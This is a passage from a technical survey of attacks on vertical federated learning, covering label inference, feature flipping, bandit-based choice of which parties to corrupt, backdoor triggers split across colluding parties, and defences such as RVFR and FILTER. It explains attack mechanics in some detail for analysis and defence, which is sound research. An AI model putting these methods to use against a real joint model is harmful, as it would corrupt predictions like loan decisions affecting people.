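where e is the first number in the error, and w_lend and w_refuse are the weights that connect the company's block to the two labels. The sign of e depends only on the correct label. The gradients for all "lend" cases therefore point in one direction, and those for all "refuse" cases point in the opposite direction. If the company knows how one loan turned out, it can work out the others.

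The pattern is weaker with more labels or layers, but *HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) shows that it often persists. The attacker in that paper knows one training case with the target label, perhaps because a customer of both firms told it the outcome. It compares that case's gradient with all the others over several rounds of training and selects only the closest matches. With the paper's standard fusion models, every case it selected had the target label on all five datasets.

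The attacker uses these cases for the rest of the training. Each time one of them comes up, it sends a single adversarial embedding in place of the real one and improves that embedding with the gradient it gets back. Meanwhile, the fusion model learns to associate the embedding with the target label. The attacker also trains its local model on its own unlabelled data before joint training. This gives it better embeddings than the other parties', so the fusion model relies on them more.

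In a two-party system, HASSLE succeeds more than 99% of the time on four datasets and about 85% of the time on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with 100 labels. Simply replaying the embedding of the one known case works 45% of the time on CIFAR-10. HASSLE gets weaker as the attacker's share of the data shrinks. In one series of tests on CIFAR-10 with one dishonest party, it succeeded 99.8% of the time with two parties in total, 79.4% with three and 52.9% with four.

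He and Chang tested eight defences, and the results varied a great deal between datasets. The strongest noise they added to the gradients reduced HASSLE's success rate to 29% on NUS-WIDE with almost no loss of accuracy. The same defence left the success rate at 100% on a set of census records used to predict income. Removing the 50 most suspicious units from the fusion model reduced the success rate to 4% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell from about 83% to 44%.

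### Does label inference depend on an accidental match?

Other label inference attacks use embeddings instead of gradients. The attacker can sort its embeddings into clusters and treat each cluster as a label. It can also add a small classifier to its trained local model and train the classifier on a few labelled cases, a method called model completion. Both methods assume that a local model learns to separate the labels during joint training.

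Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that this assumption is mostly wrong. They measured how much each layer's output reveals about the label, and found that the fusion model's most informative layer revealed 13 to 307 times as much as a local model's best layer. In their view, local models mainly learn to describe the data. Clustering works on handwritten digits because pictures of a 3 look alike and also share a label.

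To test this, they kept the same data but changed the labels. For example, the joint model had to classify digits as odd or even, so pictures of 3s and 7s shared a label without looking alike. The reported accuracy of model completion fell from 94% on the original digits to 19% on odd and even, and the accuracy of clustering fell from 86% to 17%.

These figures are misleading because Liu, Xu and colleagues rescale them to allow for guessing. A random guess is right 10% of the time among ten digits and 50% of the time between odd and even, so they divide each odd-or-even result by five. A perfect attack would therefore score only 20%. The reported 19% corresponds to guessing correctly about 93% of the time, and the 17% to about 85%. Neither attack got noticeably worse at guessing correctly.

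Results on photographs of house numbers support their argument better. Clustering starts at 20.5%, twice the rate of random guessing, and drops to roughly the guessing rate with the new labels. So label inference sometimes depends on a convenient match between the data and the labels, though the digits aren't good evidence of it. This matters for the bank, because customers who default on their loans may have little else in common.

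Liu, Xu and colleagues also doubt that gradients reveal much. They report that sorting cases by their gradients gave very low accuracy, sometimes worse than guessing, even on the digits with two parties. *HASSLE* reports perfect selections, but it tests a different method and measures something different. Liu and Xu's team score a guess for every case, while He and Chang's attacker can ignore any case it is unsure about, because a dishonest party doesn't need all the labels to prepare an attack.

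Liu and Xu's team propose moving layers from the local models to the server as a defence, so that the local models contribute less to predicting the label. Moving three layers reduces the accuracy of clustering on the house numbers from 73% to 21%, without reducing the joint model's accuracy. The accuracy of model completion falls less, from 84% to 65% on the house numbers and only from 96% to 94% on the handwritten digits.

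### An attack that needs no knowledge

An attacker who knows nothing about the server, the labels or the other parties can still do damage. Feature flipping is the name for the sign-reversing attack that Liu and colleagues use in *CoPur* when several parties lie. Each corrupted party replaces its honest embedding h_i with

h̃_i = −λ h_i, with λ greater than 1

The attack is untargeted, since the attacker doesn't choose a label. It works because an honest embedding usually supports the correct label, so the opposite embedding is likely to count against that label. Suppose the fusion model adds up scores for the correct label and predicts that label if the total is above 0. The honest parties together contribute 1, and two corrupted parties would normally contribute 0.3 each. If λ is 3, the corrupted parties contribute −0.9 each, and the total falls from 1.6 to −0.8. If a corrupted party's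 honest embedding would have been misleading, flipping it helps the server.

Unlike the other attacks here, feature flipping is designed for several corrupted parties. Their lack of coordination can be a weakness. If a fusion model multiplies two parties' numbers and both parties flip theirs, the minus signs cancel and the product is λ²h_1h_2, which makes the server more confident in the original answer.

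Feature flipping is also easier to notice than a replay. Many networks produce embeddings with no negative numbers, and a server that checks for this could reject a flipped block immediately. Normalising the blocks would undo the enlargement but not the change of sign.

### What would change for a coalition

A coalition has a larger share of the features than any of its members, and the single-party experiments suggest that this matters most when each honest party holds a small share. When Qiu and colleagues kept their attacker's share at 10% and divided the rest among more parties, the attack became more successful because no single honest party could dominate the prediction. He and Chang's results fit this pattern. On a set of larger photographs, HASSLE succeeds about 90% of the time when the attacker and three other parties each hold a quarter of every picture. It succeeds less than half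 the time when the attacker has a similar share and one honest party holds all the rest.

Replay would require the corrupted sensors to coordinate by all replaying the same moment, so that both the numbers in their blocks and the correlations between the blocks are genuine. If three sensors each replay a convincing moment of "sitting" from a different day, their blocks may not fit together. The phone's accelerometer might show someone sitting on a bus while its gyroscope shows someone at a desk.

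For the generation attack, the coalition has more numbers to adjust than a single attacker. Qiu's attacker needs two queries to test each number, and each party sends 16, so one pass takes 32 queries for one party and 96 for three. But the larger block may need less adjustment to change the prediction, so the coalition could need more or fewer queries in total.

Substitute models should improve because the coalition knows more of the server's real input. A dominating input would also have to outweigh contributions from fewer honest parties.

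Cooperation may help attackers most with inferring labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues assume that attackers don't cooperate, and find that each local model reveals less about the labels as the number of parties grows. A coalition could combine its members' embeddings and gradients before looking for patterns, and so recover some of the information spread across them. Also, only one member would need to know a labelled case.

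## Choosing which parties to compromise

Coalitions of the same size can differ greatly in their power to change the prediction. An attacker who can corrupt three of ten sensors has 120 coalitions to choose from, and some of them may be unable to change the prediction at all.

The choice of parties matters partly because they hold unequal shares of the useful information, so a trained fusion model relies on some parties' embeddings more than others. Choosing is easy if the model only adds up contributions and there are two labels, because the attacker can test the parties one at a time and take those with the largest effects on the prediction.

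Testing parties one at a time can fail when blocks matter in combination. Suppose a server computes

s = 0.5h_1 + 0.4h_2 + h_3 × h_4

and gives the target label if s is above 2. The honest values are all 0, and a corrupted party can send anything from −2 to 2. Party 1 alone raises the score to 1 and party 2 alone raises it to 0.8, while parties 3 and 4 have no effect alone. An attacker who ranks the parties by these results picks 1 and 2, reaches 1.8 and fails. Parties 3 and 4 together reach 4, and they are the only pair that succeeds.

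Real fusion models probably rely on combinations too. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* describes how one dishonest party can make a joint model much less accurate by corrupting its own features during training so that they no longer correspond to the other parties' features.

Parties can also hold overlapping information. A phone's accelerometer and gyroscope record many of the same movements, so an attacker who already controls one may gain little from the other. *VGFL-SA* (2025), which describes an attack on joint models for networks of linked cases, reports diminishing returns of this kind. On a citation network with four parties, the joint model's accuracy is 62.4% with one corrupted party, 56.8% with two and 55.2% with three.

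### An attacker who can switch coalitions

The attacks by Pang's and Qiu's teams fix the corrupted party in advance. In the attack by Yao and colleagues, an outside adversary searches for the best coalition as the attack proceeds and corrupts at most C of the M channels at a time. The adversary has no test data in advance and learns only from the probabilities that the server returns.

In each round of the attack, the adversary picks a coalition, attacks a batch of cases with it and records the success rate. It can pick a different coalition in the next round. In a targeted attack, it only attacks cases that the server wouldn't otherwise give the target label, so the success rate doesn't include predictions that already had that label.

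Write S_t for the coalition in round t, and A*(S_t) for the success rate that this coalition reaches with its best false embeddings. Over T rounds, the adversary wants to solve

max over S_1, …, S_T of E[ A*(S_1) + A*(S_2) + … + A*(S_T) ], with C parties in each S_t

where E is the average over the randomness in the cases and the search. This splits the attack into two problems. The inner problem is to find the best false embeddings for a given coalition, within a limit on the size of the change. The outer problem is to choose the coalition.

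### Estimating the gradient from repeated queries

The inner problem is the joint attack from *CoPur* with a limit added, but this adversary can't calculate the gradient because it doesn't have the fusion model. Yao and colleagues estimate it with natural evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes and observes their effect on the loss:

gradient ≈ (1/(σn)) Σ_j δ_j · ℓ(η + σδ_j)

Here η is the current change to the coalition's blocks, each δ_j is a list of random numbers, σ is a small step and n is the number of trials. The adversary runs the trials in pairs, one with δ and one with −δ.

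Suppose the coalition controls two numbers, with σ = 0.1 and a random list of (1, −2). The adversary raises the first number by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.2, and the loss is 0.70. With the opposite changes, the loss is 0.74. The difference is −0.04, and dividing it by 2σ gives −0.2. Multiplying the list by −0.2 gives an estimated gradient of (−0.2, 0.4). To lower the loss, the adversary moves the first number up and the second down. One pair of opposite changes gives only a rough estimate, but the average over many pairs is more accurate.

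The adversary can choose how many trials to use, regardless of block length. Qiu's attacker, by contrast, needs two queries for every number it controls. In one of Yao's experiments each party sends 512 numbers, so Qiu's method would need 2,048 queries to estimate one gradient for a coalition of two, but the server in the experiments allows only 2,000 per case.

### Treating each coalition as a slot machine

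Yao and colleagues solve the outer problem by treating it as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines (the "arms") with unknown average payouts. The gambler can only find the best machine by trying several, but every play on a poor machine costs money. Here, each possible coalition is an arm, attacking a batch of cases is one play, and the success rate is the payout.

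The number of arms is the number of ways to choose C parties from M. For three sensors out of ten, it is

N = (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

Bandit methods are judged by their regret, which is the total payout lost by not playing the best arm every time:

R(T) = Σ_t (μ* − μ_t)

where μ* is the best coalition's average success rate and μ_t is the average for the coalition in round t. If the best coalition succeeds 80% of the time, a round with one that succeeds 50% of the time adds 0.3 to the regret.

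Thompson sampling is a standard way to keep regret low. For each coalition, the adversary tracks the average success rate so far and how uncertain that average is. The uncertainty shrinks as the adversary tries the coalition more often. Before each round, the adversary draws a random number for every coalition from a bell curve centered on its average, with a width set by its uncertainty. It then attacks with the coalition whose number is highest. This way, it often picks coalitions that have done well but still sometimes tries those it has used little.

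This is slow when there are many coalitions. In Yao's version, the standard deviation of the draws is still about 0.32 after nine tries. A coalition that averages 40% will then outdraw one that averages 80% nearly a fifth of the time. If 119 coalitions average 40%, at least one of them will usually outdraw the best, even after more than a thousand rounds.

The researchers therefore restrict the search to competitive coalitions. A coalition is competitive if its highest success rate so far, averaged over rounds, is at least the leading coalition's average success rate. Suppose a coalition has had success rates of 30%, 50% and 40%. Its highest rate so far was 30% after the first round and 50% after the second and third, which averages 43%. If the leader averages 80%, the adversary stops trying this coalition. The adversary starts making this comparison after a warm-up period of ordinary Thompson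 sampling and repeats it every round, so a rejected coalition can return if the leader's average falls.

The rule should work better with large batches. If a coalition's true success rate is 50%, chance alone gives its measured rate a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points in batches of 16, but only about 2 points in batches of 512. With small batches, a few lucky rounds can keep a weak coalition under consideration.

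### The regret bound

Let D be the number of competitive coalitions. Yao and colleagues give an upper bound on the expected regret of

(N − D) O(1) + D O(log T)

The first term means that the attacker wastes at most a fixed number of rounds on each uncompetitive coalition, however long the attack lasts. The second means that the rounds wasted on each competitive coalition can keep growing, but only with the logarithm of T. For ordinary Thompson sampling, Yao and colleagues give a bound of N O(log T), so the wasted rounds can keep growing for every coalition. If five of 120 coalitions are competitive, the restriction reduces the number of coalitions for which this can happen from 120 to five.

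But this fixed number can be very large. One term in the proof is 4N/Δ², where Δ is the difference between a coalition's average success rate and the best coalition's. With N = 120 coalitions and Δ = 0.1, this term alone allows 48,000 wasted rounds. The bound is therefore of little use for an attack that lasts a few hundred rounds.

The proof also appears to have a gap. It limits the probability of missing the best coalition in a given round with an expression that always exceeds 1 when success rates lie between 0 and 1. It then applies an inequality that holds only for values below 1. The bound may still be correct, but the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

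### What the experiments found

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets and ran each experiment ten times.

| Dataset | What the server predicts | Parties | Labels | Cases per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Whether a credit card customer will default | 6 | 2 | 32 |
| Real-Sim | One of two labels, from 20,958 features | 10 | 2 | 512 |
| FashionMNIST | The type of clothing in a picture | 7 | 10 | 128 |
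| CIFAR-10 | The animal or vehicle in a photograph | 8 | 10 | 32 |
| Caltech-7 | The object in a photograph | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 6 | 2 | 64 |

(The paper's description of the experiments gives Credit six parties, but its summary of the datasets gives seven.)

They compared their method with four alternatives: always using the best coalition, always using one random coalition, picking a new random coalition every round, and ordinary Thompson sampling. Their method succeeded 38% to 99% of the time in targeted attacks and 41% to 99% in untargeted ones, depending on the dataset. On every dataset, the best coalition did much better than the others. Random choice never improved, because it ignores earlier results. Both forms of Thompson sampling approached the best coalition's success rate, and their restricted form did so faster and more steadily.

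On FashionMNIST, the adversary could corrupt two of the seven parties, which gives 21 possible pairs. The restricted search first settled on the wrong pair, but after 140 rounds it consistently chose parties 1 and 7. At 128 cases a round, that is about 18,000 attacked cases. Ordinary Thompson sampling was still trying different pairs at that point.

Parties 1 and 7 are a slightly surprising winning pair. Each party holds a strip of the picture four pixels wide, so if the researchers numbered the strips in order, these two hold opposite edges, where there is usually less to see. The target was label 7, which is "sneaker" in this dataset. If the strips run horizontally, the pair may have won because a low shoe leaves the top and bottom of the picture empty, while a coat or a dress fills them. A party that contributes little to ordinary accuracy could then be very useful for one particular target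 label.

The researchers also divided the FashionMNIST pictures among 16 and 28 parties, which gave up to 3,276 possible coalitions. The advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling grew with the number of coalitions. They tested 11,440 and 12,870 coalitions only in a simulation that replaced the attacks with random numbers, so those results apply to the search but not to the attack.

The comparison leaves out the obvious method of testing each party alone and combining the strongest. With 28 parties, that takes 28 tests instead of a search through 3,276 coalitions. It would fail in the four-party example above, but it might do well on these datasets. The results show that coalitions differ in power, but not how much of the difference comes from particular combinations rather than the strength of individual parties.

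In every dataset except Caltech-7, where each party holds a different description of the same photograph, the researchers gave the parties equal shares of the features. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, criticise such artificial splits because they don't reflect how real organisations' data differ. A bank and a small retailer probably differ in influence far more than two parties holding strips of the same picture. Choosing the right coalition may therefore matter more in practice, but an attacker may also be able to guess it without a search.

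### More parties, more queries and larger changes

Larger coalitions succeed more often and need fewer queries. Yao and colleagues found that the average number of queries needed to succeed on half of the cases in Credit and Real-Sim fell as the coalition grew. A coalition of the same size needed more queries among ten parties than among seven, because each party then held fewer features. In these tests the adversary could move each number by up to 80% of the coalition's normal range, a generous limit.

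A larger fusion model was not necessarily harder to attack. Adding three layers to the Real-Sim model reduced the number of queries needed, while adding another dropout layer increased it.

On FashionMNIST, attack success generally rose with both the number of queries the server allowed per case and the permitted size of the change.

The researchers tested three defences on the same dataset: adding random noise to the embeddings and taking a majority vote over 100 predictions, using dropout in the fusion model, and passing the embeddings through a network trained to reconstruct honest ones. None of the three stopped every attack, but all reduced the success of targeted ones. Against untargeted attacks with a tighter limit on the changes, noise and dropout made little difference, while reconstruction cut the success rate by between 35% and 72%.

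A test against a randomly chosen coalition can make a defence look better than it is, so testers should also search for the strongest one. A tester with full access to a ten-sensor system can try all 120 coalitions of three. The targeted experiment on the sensor data in *CoPur* corrupts only the tenth sensor, and corrupting a different one might do more damage.

### If the server limits queries

The experiments allow 2,000 queries per case, far more than an honest party would normally need to resend lost messages. A lower limit would make the adversary's gradient estimates poor, and with only a handful of queries the adversary could hardly estimate a gradient at all.

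The server could also store the first block it receives for each case and reject any later version that differs. Honest parties could still resend lost messages, because their data and local models haven't changed and they would send the same numbers again. Natural evolution strategies need different numbers each time, so this check would prevent an attacker from using them to estimate gradients.

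These measures only affect the inner problem. The adversary could prepare embeddings another way, such as by replaying old ones, and still use the bandit to choose the coalition, which takes only one answer per case. Liu and Jiang designed PGAC to avoid queries altogether, but it relies on training gradients, which an outsider who arrives after training wouldn't have.

### If the server hides its probabilities

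Researchers disagree about whether parties would see the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues think the parties need them to make their own decisions. Zhao and colleagues argue that giving feature suppliers this access conflicts with how vertical federated learning works, because the party with the labels doesn't have to tell the others anything about the task, not even how many labels there are. They make this argument about attacks prepared during training, but it applies here too. For example, an insurer that buys data from a fitness tracker company has little reason to send that company risk scores.

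If the server returns only the predicted label, the adversary cannot tell whether a small change has brought the prediction closer to the target. The loss appears constant until the label flips, so the adversary learns nothing from most random trials. The outer problem of choosing which parties to compromise is unaffected, because the adversary can calculate its success rate from the labels alone.

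A dishonest party that sees only labels can also attack effectively. *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies one such party in a system where the server rejects suspicious embeddings. The party first behaves honestly on a small, representative set of cases and collects the server's predictions. It uses them to train a substitute for the joint model and an imitation of the server's detector, then designs false inputs that fool both. With one type of image model, this attack succeeded 90.4% of the time, while four earlier attacks succeeded less than half the time.

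Returning nothing is safer because the adversary then has no success rates to compare, unless it can see the results another way, for instance by learning whether a customer gets the loan.

### If the parties stay the same

The bandit assumes that each coalition's average success rate stays the same throughout the attack. This is reasonable if the same parties keep using the same models. If the operator retrains the models or replaces a party, the adversary's earlier results may no longer apply, and it may have to restart the search.

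However, operators can't easily change the parties in response to an attack. Zhao and colleagues point out that every party must take part in every prediction, so removing a suspect usually means rebuilding the whole system. A bank that suspects its finance company might have to keep using the company's embeddings until the bank trains a new model.

The ability to switch coalitions is harder to justify. The limit of C parties applies to each round separately, so an adversary that tries all 120 coalitions will have tampered with all ten sensors by the end. That is plausible for an intruder on a shared network who can reach every channel but lacks the computing power or bandwidth to alter more than three at once. If the adversary has to break into each party separately, the limit is much less plausible, because an adversary that has compromised all ten can attack with all ten.

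If the corrupted parties are themselves dishonest businesses, the coalition is whoever has agreed to take part, so the bandit algorithm has only one coalition to choose from. An adversary who wants to recruit partners has to judge their influence beforehand. In systems that pay parties according to how much they contribute to each prediction, the payments could help the adversary do this.

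## Coalitions that prepare the attack during training

A finance company that is dishonest from the start can use training to link a hidden pattern in its embeddings, known as a trigger, with "lend". Researchers call this link a backdoor. The company then sends the trigger whenever it wants a loan approved. The model still predicts normally without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor.

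In many attacks on ordinary models, the attacker adds the trigger to training cases and changes their labels. Here the bank holds the labels, so the company can't change them. It has to use label inference to find past customers who repaid, then put the trigger in its own embeddings for those customers. The labels stay correct, and the trigger appears in training only alongside "lend".

A coalition can also split the trigger. The finance company might alter one number in its block while a retailer alters another, so that each block changes less and the fusion model learns the two changes together.

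### Why a few features are enough

Take the loan server from the gradient-descent example, where a score of s gives "lend" a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). One number t in the finance company's block is normally 0, and the company sets it to 1 for some customers who repaid. The score includes the term w·t, and training adjusts the weight w. For a customer who repaid, the slope of the loss is

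∂ℓ/∂w = −(1 − p)·t

This is never positive, so every poisoned case raises w. Customers who defaulted would lower w, but t is 0 for all of them. After many rounds, w might reach 6. If the bank's data then contributes −4 to a new applicant's score and the company sends t = 1, the score rises to 2 and the probability of "lend" is 88%.

The company needs only one number with a large weight. An attacker who doesn't tamper with training has to accept weights that reflect how informative its data is. Qiu's attacker, for example, behaved honestly in training and then needed more than half of each CIFAR-10 photograph to do well. *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested four backdoor attacks by a party that held an eighth of each photograph and poisoned 3% of the training cases. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 54% and 95% of the time. The two papers used different models, so the comparison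 is rough, but the gap between an eighth and more than half of each photograph is large.

A backdoor also makes the attack easier at prediction time. Zhao and colleagues point out that the party always controls its own block, so it can always insert the trigger. It needs no queries or probabilities at that stage, so limiting either would not stop it.

The attack can fail when the honest data already predicts repayment well. If the model uses that data to give a customer a 99% chance of repaying, 1 − p in the slope is only 0.01, so that customer hardly changes w.

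### BadVFL and the divided trigger

*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes an attack by one dishonest party and a version for several. The attacker picks two labels, say "dog" and "cat", and adds a small pattern of pixels to its part of some dog photographs. It then slightly alters some of its cat photographs so that their embeddings are close to those of the dogs with the pattern. The server correctly labels the altered photographs "cat", so the fusion model learns to associate such embeddings with that label. At prediction time, a dog with the pattern produces a similar embedding, so the model is likely to label it "cat".

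When two parties each hold half of every CIFAR-10 photograph, the attack succeeds 85% of the time for a random pair of labels and 89% of the time if the attacker chooses two labels whose embeddings are already close. Accuracy on ordinary photographs falls from 81% to 77% with the random pair and to 76% with the chosen pair.

In the version with several attackers, they share a small set of labelled images. Each attacker uses these images to guess the labels of the training cases, and the attackers vote on the guesses. They then insert their own pieces of the trigger at the same time.

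Naseri and colleagues tested this with ten parties, two of them dishonest. They cut a 5 by 5 pixel pattern into pieces of 5 by 3 and 5 by 2, and compared the pair with a single attacker who used the whole pattern. The pair succeeded 78.2% of the time and the single attacker 77.1%. A difference of about one point in one setting is too small to show that dividing the trigger makes the attack stronger. Ordinary accuracy was 84.1% without an attack, 80.3% with the pair and 77.5% with the single attacker, so the divided trigger did less damage that the server might notice. The researchers suggest that a smaller piece disturbs each party's data less.

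(There is a puzzle in this comparison. CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide, so if the ten parties held equal strips, each strip was about three pixels wide. It is hard to see how the single attacker fitted a pattern five pixels wide into one.)

The paper first states that extra honest parties don't reduce the attack's success, then later states that they do. The results support the later statement. On CIFAR-10, a single attacker's success rate falls from 89% with two parties to 77% with ten, even though the attacker in the ten-party system poisoned twice the share of cases.

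### Attackers who pool their data

In *BadVFL*, the colluding parties share labelled examples and votes. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, let them share their raw data too. Their example is a group of hijacked military drones that exchange data by radio. Some drones may be too far apart to communicate directly, so the paper studies how the links between attackers affect the attack. It proceeds as follows:

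1. Each attacker sends its part of every training case to the attackers it has a direct link with.
2. Each attacker uses the parts it now holds, and a few hundred cases with known labels, to train a model that recognises the target label.
3. One attacker collects everyone's guesses, keeps the cases that enough attackers chose, and sends the list back to the others.
4. During joint training, the attackers insert their pieces of the trigger into some of the listed cases, amounting to 1% of the training set or less. They also replace their own parts of those cases with generated data that resembles the target label.

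On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeds 98% of the time with the replacement and 12% without it. Lee and colleagues explain that the generated features vary and are harder to recognise, so the fusion model relies more on the trigger. In the loan example, this would correspond to keeping 1 − p large.

The coalition works out the labels before joint training begins, so it doesn't need the server's gradients to infer them. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the gradients cuts the success rate of VILLAIN, an earlier attack that does need them, from 67% to 2%, but cuts that of the cooperative attack only from 94% to 90%. The noise also lowers ordinary accuracy under the cooperative attack from 58% to 48%, although the paper calls the loss of accuracy insignificant.

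### Agreement, numbers and links

A test in which the attackers skip the vote gives the clearest evidence that coordination helps. Each attacker instead uses its own guesses to decide where to insert its piece of the trigger. The table gives the attack success rates and their spread between runs.

| Dataset | With a vote | Without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% ± 33.5 | 0.2% ± 0.5 |
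| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 78.6% ± 22.3 | 25.0% ± 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 98.8% ± 1.5 | 34.5% ± 38.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 74.0% ± 48.7 | 24.0% ± 45.4 |

Without a vote, different attackers pick different cases, and the fusion model often receives only part of the trigger. Suppose five attackers each independently recognise 80% of the target cases. All five recognise the same case only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, so two-thirds of the cases would carry an incomplete trigger. The paper's formal voting rule requires four of the five votes. Under that rule, the attackers would agree on 74% of the target cases, and all of those could carry the complete trigger.

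The spreads are very large because individual runs tend to either work or fail outright. For instance, four runs would give 25% ± 50 if one succeeded every time and the other three never did. The averages are therefore imprecise, but voting does better on all four datasets.

This is close to the comparison missing for attacks at prediction time, which would test the same coalition with and without coordination. But here the attackers vote on which past cases to poison. At prediction time, they already know which case they are attacking, so the benefit of voting is not evidence that choosing their false blocks jointly would help as much.

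In the main experiments, five of the ten parties were dishonest. Lee and colleagues also tried two, four and eight, keeping the trigger's total area at 32 pixels, and the attack generally succeeded more often with more attackers. But a larger coalition also has more data for guessing labels and replaces more of each poisoned case, so these results don't show that splitting the trigger more finely helps.

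More links between attackers also helped. The researchers measured these links by algebraic connectivity, ρ, which describes how well connected a network is. For ten attackers, ρ is about 0.1 if they form a line and 10 if every pair has a link. An attacker in a line sees the data of at most three parties, including its own. With ten attackers in a line among twenty parties, the attackers could not agree on a single case to poison on MNIST or SVHN. As the researchers added links, the disturbance to the fusion model's training rose quickly and levelled off at a ρ of around 1, so a coalition doesn't need a link between every pair.

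The paper also gives a bound on how well training can settle during the attack. Let F be the average loss, K the number of parties plus the server, and δ(ρ) a limit on the average squared change that the attack makes to a gradient. Then, over the rounds of training,

smallest average ‖∇F‖² ≤ (terms that can shrink to zero) + 2K·δ(ρ)

The researchers assume that δ grows with ρ, and their measurements broadly support this. However, the bound concerns the joint model's training and does not give a success rate for the backdoor.

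The attackers can place the trigger by together building one large pattern across neighbouring parts of the image, or each can insert a small pattern of its own. The single pattern succeeded 93% of the time on MNIST, compared with 74% for the separate patterns.

### Would real parties know enough?

Zhao and colleagues doubt that such attacks are practical, arguing that feature suppliers may know nothing about the task. Every backdoor attack they review requires the attacker to identify some training cases with the target label, so they conclude that none is feasible if the attacker cannot do this. They also find that gradients reveal labels only early in training, before embeddings become useful.

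The cooperative attack avoids the problem with gradients but still needs 350 to 560 labelled cases, depending on the dataset. A fitness tracker company might have no way to get these labels from an insurer. The finance company in the loan example would probably find it easier, since it knows what the joint model is for and which of its own customers defaulted.

### Training each party separately

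In *RVFR*, Liu and colleagues change the training process so that poisoned cases do less harm. The server first trains each party's local model separately, with a temporary fusion model that it later discards. This quarantine stops a dishonest party from influencing the gradients that honest parties receive. It may work less well when the parties' data is useful only in combination. For example, the phone's local model would have to learn about treadmill running without the watch's data.

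The server then records every party's final embeddings and arranges them in a matrix H, with one column for each training case. It splits the matrix into two parts:

H = L + E

Here L holds the honest embeddings and E holds the attack's changes. The split is possible because honest blocks are correlated. A combined embedding might contain 128 numbers but vary in only ten independent ways, so all honest cases lie in a ten-dimensional subspace. The server learns this subspace with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. A penalty on the total length of E's columns favours solutions in which most columns are zero, so a few poisoned cases should have little effect on the subspace.

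The server next uses the subspace to purify each training embedding, and trains the final fusion model on the results.

For a linear version of the autoencoder, Liu and colleagues prove that the server recovers the subspace exactly if the poisoned fraction β satisfies

β/(1 − β) ≤ 9/(121μr)

where r is the number of dimensions and μ measures how unevenly the cases define them. The best possible value of μ is 1. With ten dimensions, this allows the attacker to poison at most 0.74% of the cases. The 1% that Lee's coalition poisons is covered only if r is 7 or less, and the 3% in Hu's tests only if r is 2 or less. The condition counts cases rather than parties, so attackers who agree on the same cases use up no more of the limit than a single attacker would.

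The experiment uses the NUS-WIDE photographs and one dishonest party, whose trigger is the value 1 in the last text feature. Backdoor accuracy is how often the trigger produces the label "buildings".

| | No defence | Noise on gradients | Fewer gradient entries | RVFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four parties, backdoor accuracy | 49.3% | 31.7% | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| Four parties, ordinary accuracy | 86.4% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
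| Two parties, backdoor accuracy | 99.3% | 35.3% | 23.5% | 9.5% |
| Two parties, ordinary accuracy | 86.6% | 82.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

RVFR defends best against the backdoor in both systems, though it lowers ordinary accuracy by about three points with four parties. The proof that purification recovers the honest embeddings requires more than half of the parties to be honest, so it doesn't cover the two-party result. The server also purifies embeddings at prediction time, but these figures measure only a backdoor, so they don't show how RVFR would perform against a party that behaves honestly in training and then optimises its block against the finished model.

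### Replacing the fusion model late in training

FILTER, a defence by Hu and colleagues, lets the backdoor form and then trains a clean replacement for the fusion model. It assumes the attacker already knows some labels, so it doesn't depend on keeping them secret. It starts at round 85 of 100 and uses two filters.

The first filter checks whether one party sends almost identical blocks for several cases with the same label. If so, the server assigns random labels to the largest such group. This catches attackers who replace whole blocks with a fixed trigger.

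The second filter uses the loss. A backdoored model is usually very confident about poisoned cases, so their loss is unusually low. The server starts a new fusion model and trains it at first on only the 15% of cases with the highest loss under the old one. It then adds more cases according to the score

ℓ_old / |ℓ_old − ℓ_new|

A poisoned case with a loss of 0.01 under the old model and 2 under the new one would score about 0.005, while an honest case with losses of 0.10 and 0.15 would score 2. The server adds the high-scoring cases first and eventually trains on about 90% of all cases. In the last rounds, it shuffles the labels of the remaining cases to break any association between the trigger and the target label.

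With two parties, FILTER cuts VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 10.5%, about the rate of random guessing, while ordinary accuracy falls by less than two points. With eight parties, the four attacks succeed at most 23% of the time against FILTER on CIFAR-10. The defence is weakest against BadVFL on handwritten digits, where the attack's success rate falls only from 46% to 27%. Hu and colleagues suggest that some attacks don't produce the very low losses that the second filter relies on. A few results are identical to two decimal places for different attacks, probably because of copying errors, so small differences between the attacks mean little.

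An attacker might try to avoid the filters by changing when it poisons the data, but starting at round 90 or stopping at round 97 made the attack less successful than it was with the default timing.

FILTER removes a backdoor from the fusion model but doesn't check the embeddings that arrive afterwards, so a coalition could still attack the clean model with the gradient method in *CoPur*. *VFLIP* (2024) checks those later embeddings for blocks whose relationship to the others differs from what it was during training.

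Hu and colleagues tested FILTER against only one dishonest party at a time. The first filter checks each party separately and would probably miss Lee's coalition, whose generated data varies from case to case. The second filter should be less sensitive to how the attackers divide the trigger, because it measures the loss on the whole case. But if the fusion model learns a split trigger less firmly, the loss might stay high enough for the attack to go undetected.

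## How many corrupted parties can be tolerated, and defences by voting and noise

Clean training gives the server a fusion model without a backdoor, but the model still depends on the blocks it receives at prediction time. If enough of those blocks are false, no server can guarantee the right label. The number required depends mainly on how much the parties' data overlap.

### The limit on any defence

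Let d be the number of parties whose honest blocks differ between two possible cases with different correct labels. For example, if four of ten sensors send different blocks for a minute of sitting and a minute of standing, while the other six send the same blocks for both, then d is 4.

| What happens | Sensors 1 and 2 | Sensors 3 and 4 | Sensors 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sits, all sensors honest | sitting | sitting | same in both cases |
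| User stands, all sensors honest | standing | standing | same in both cases |
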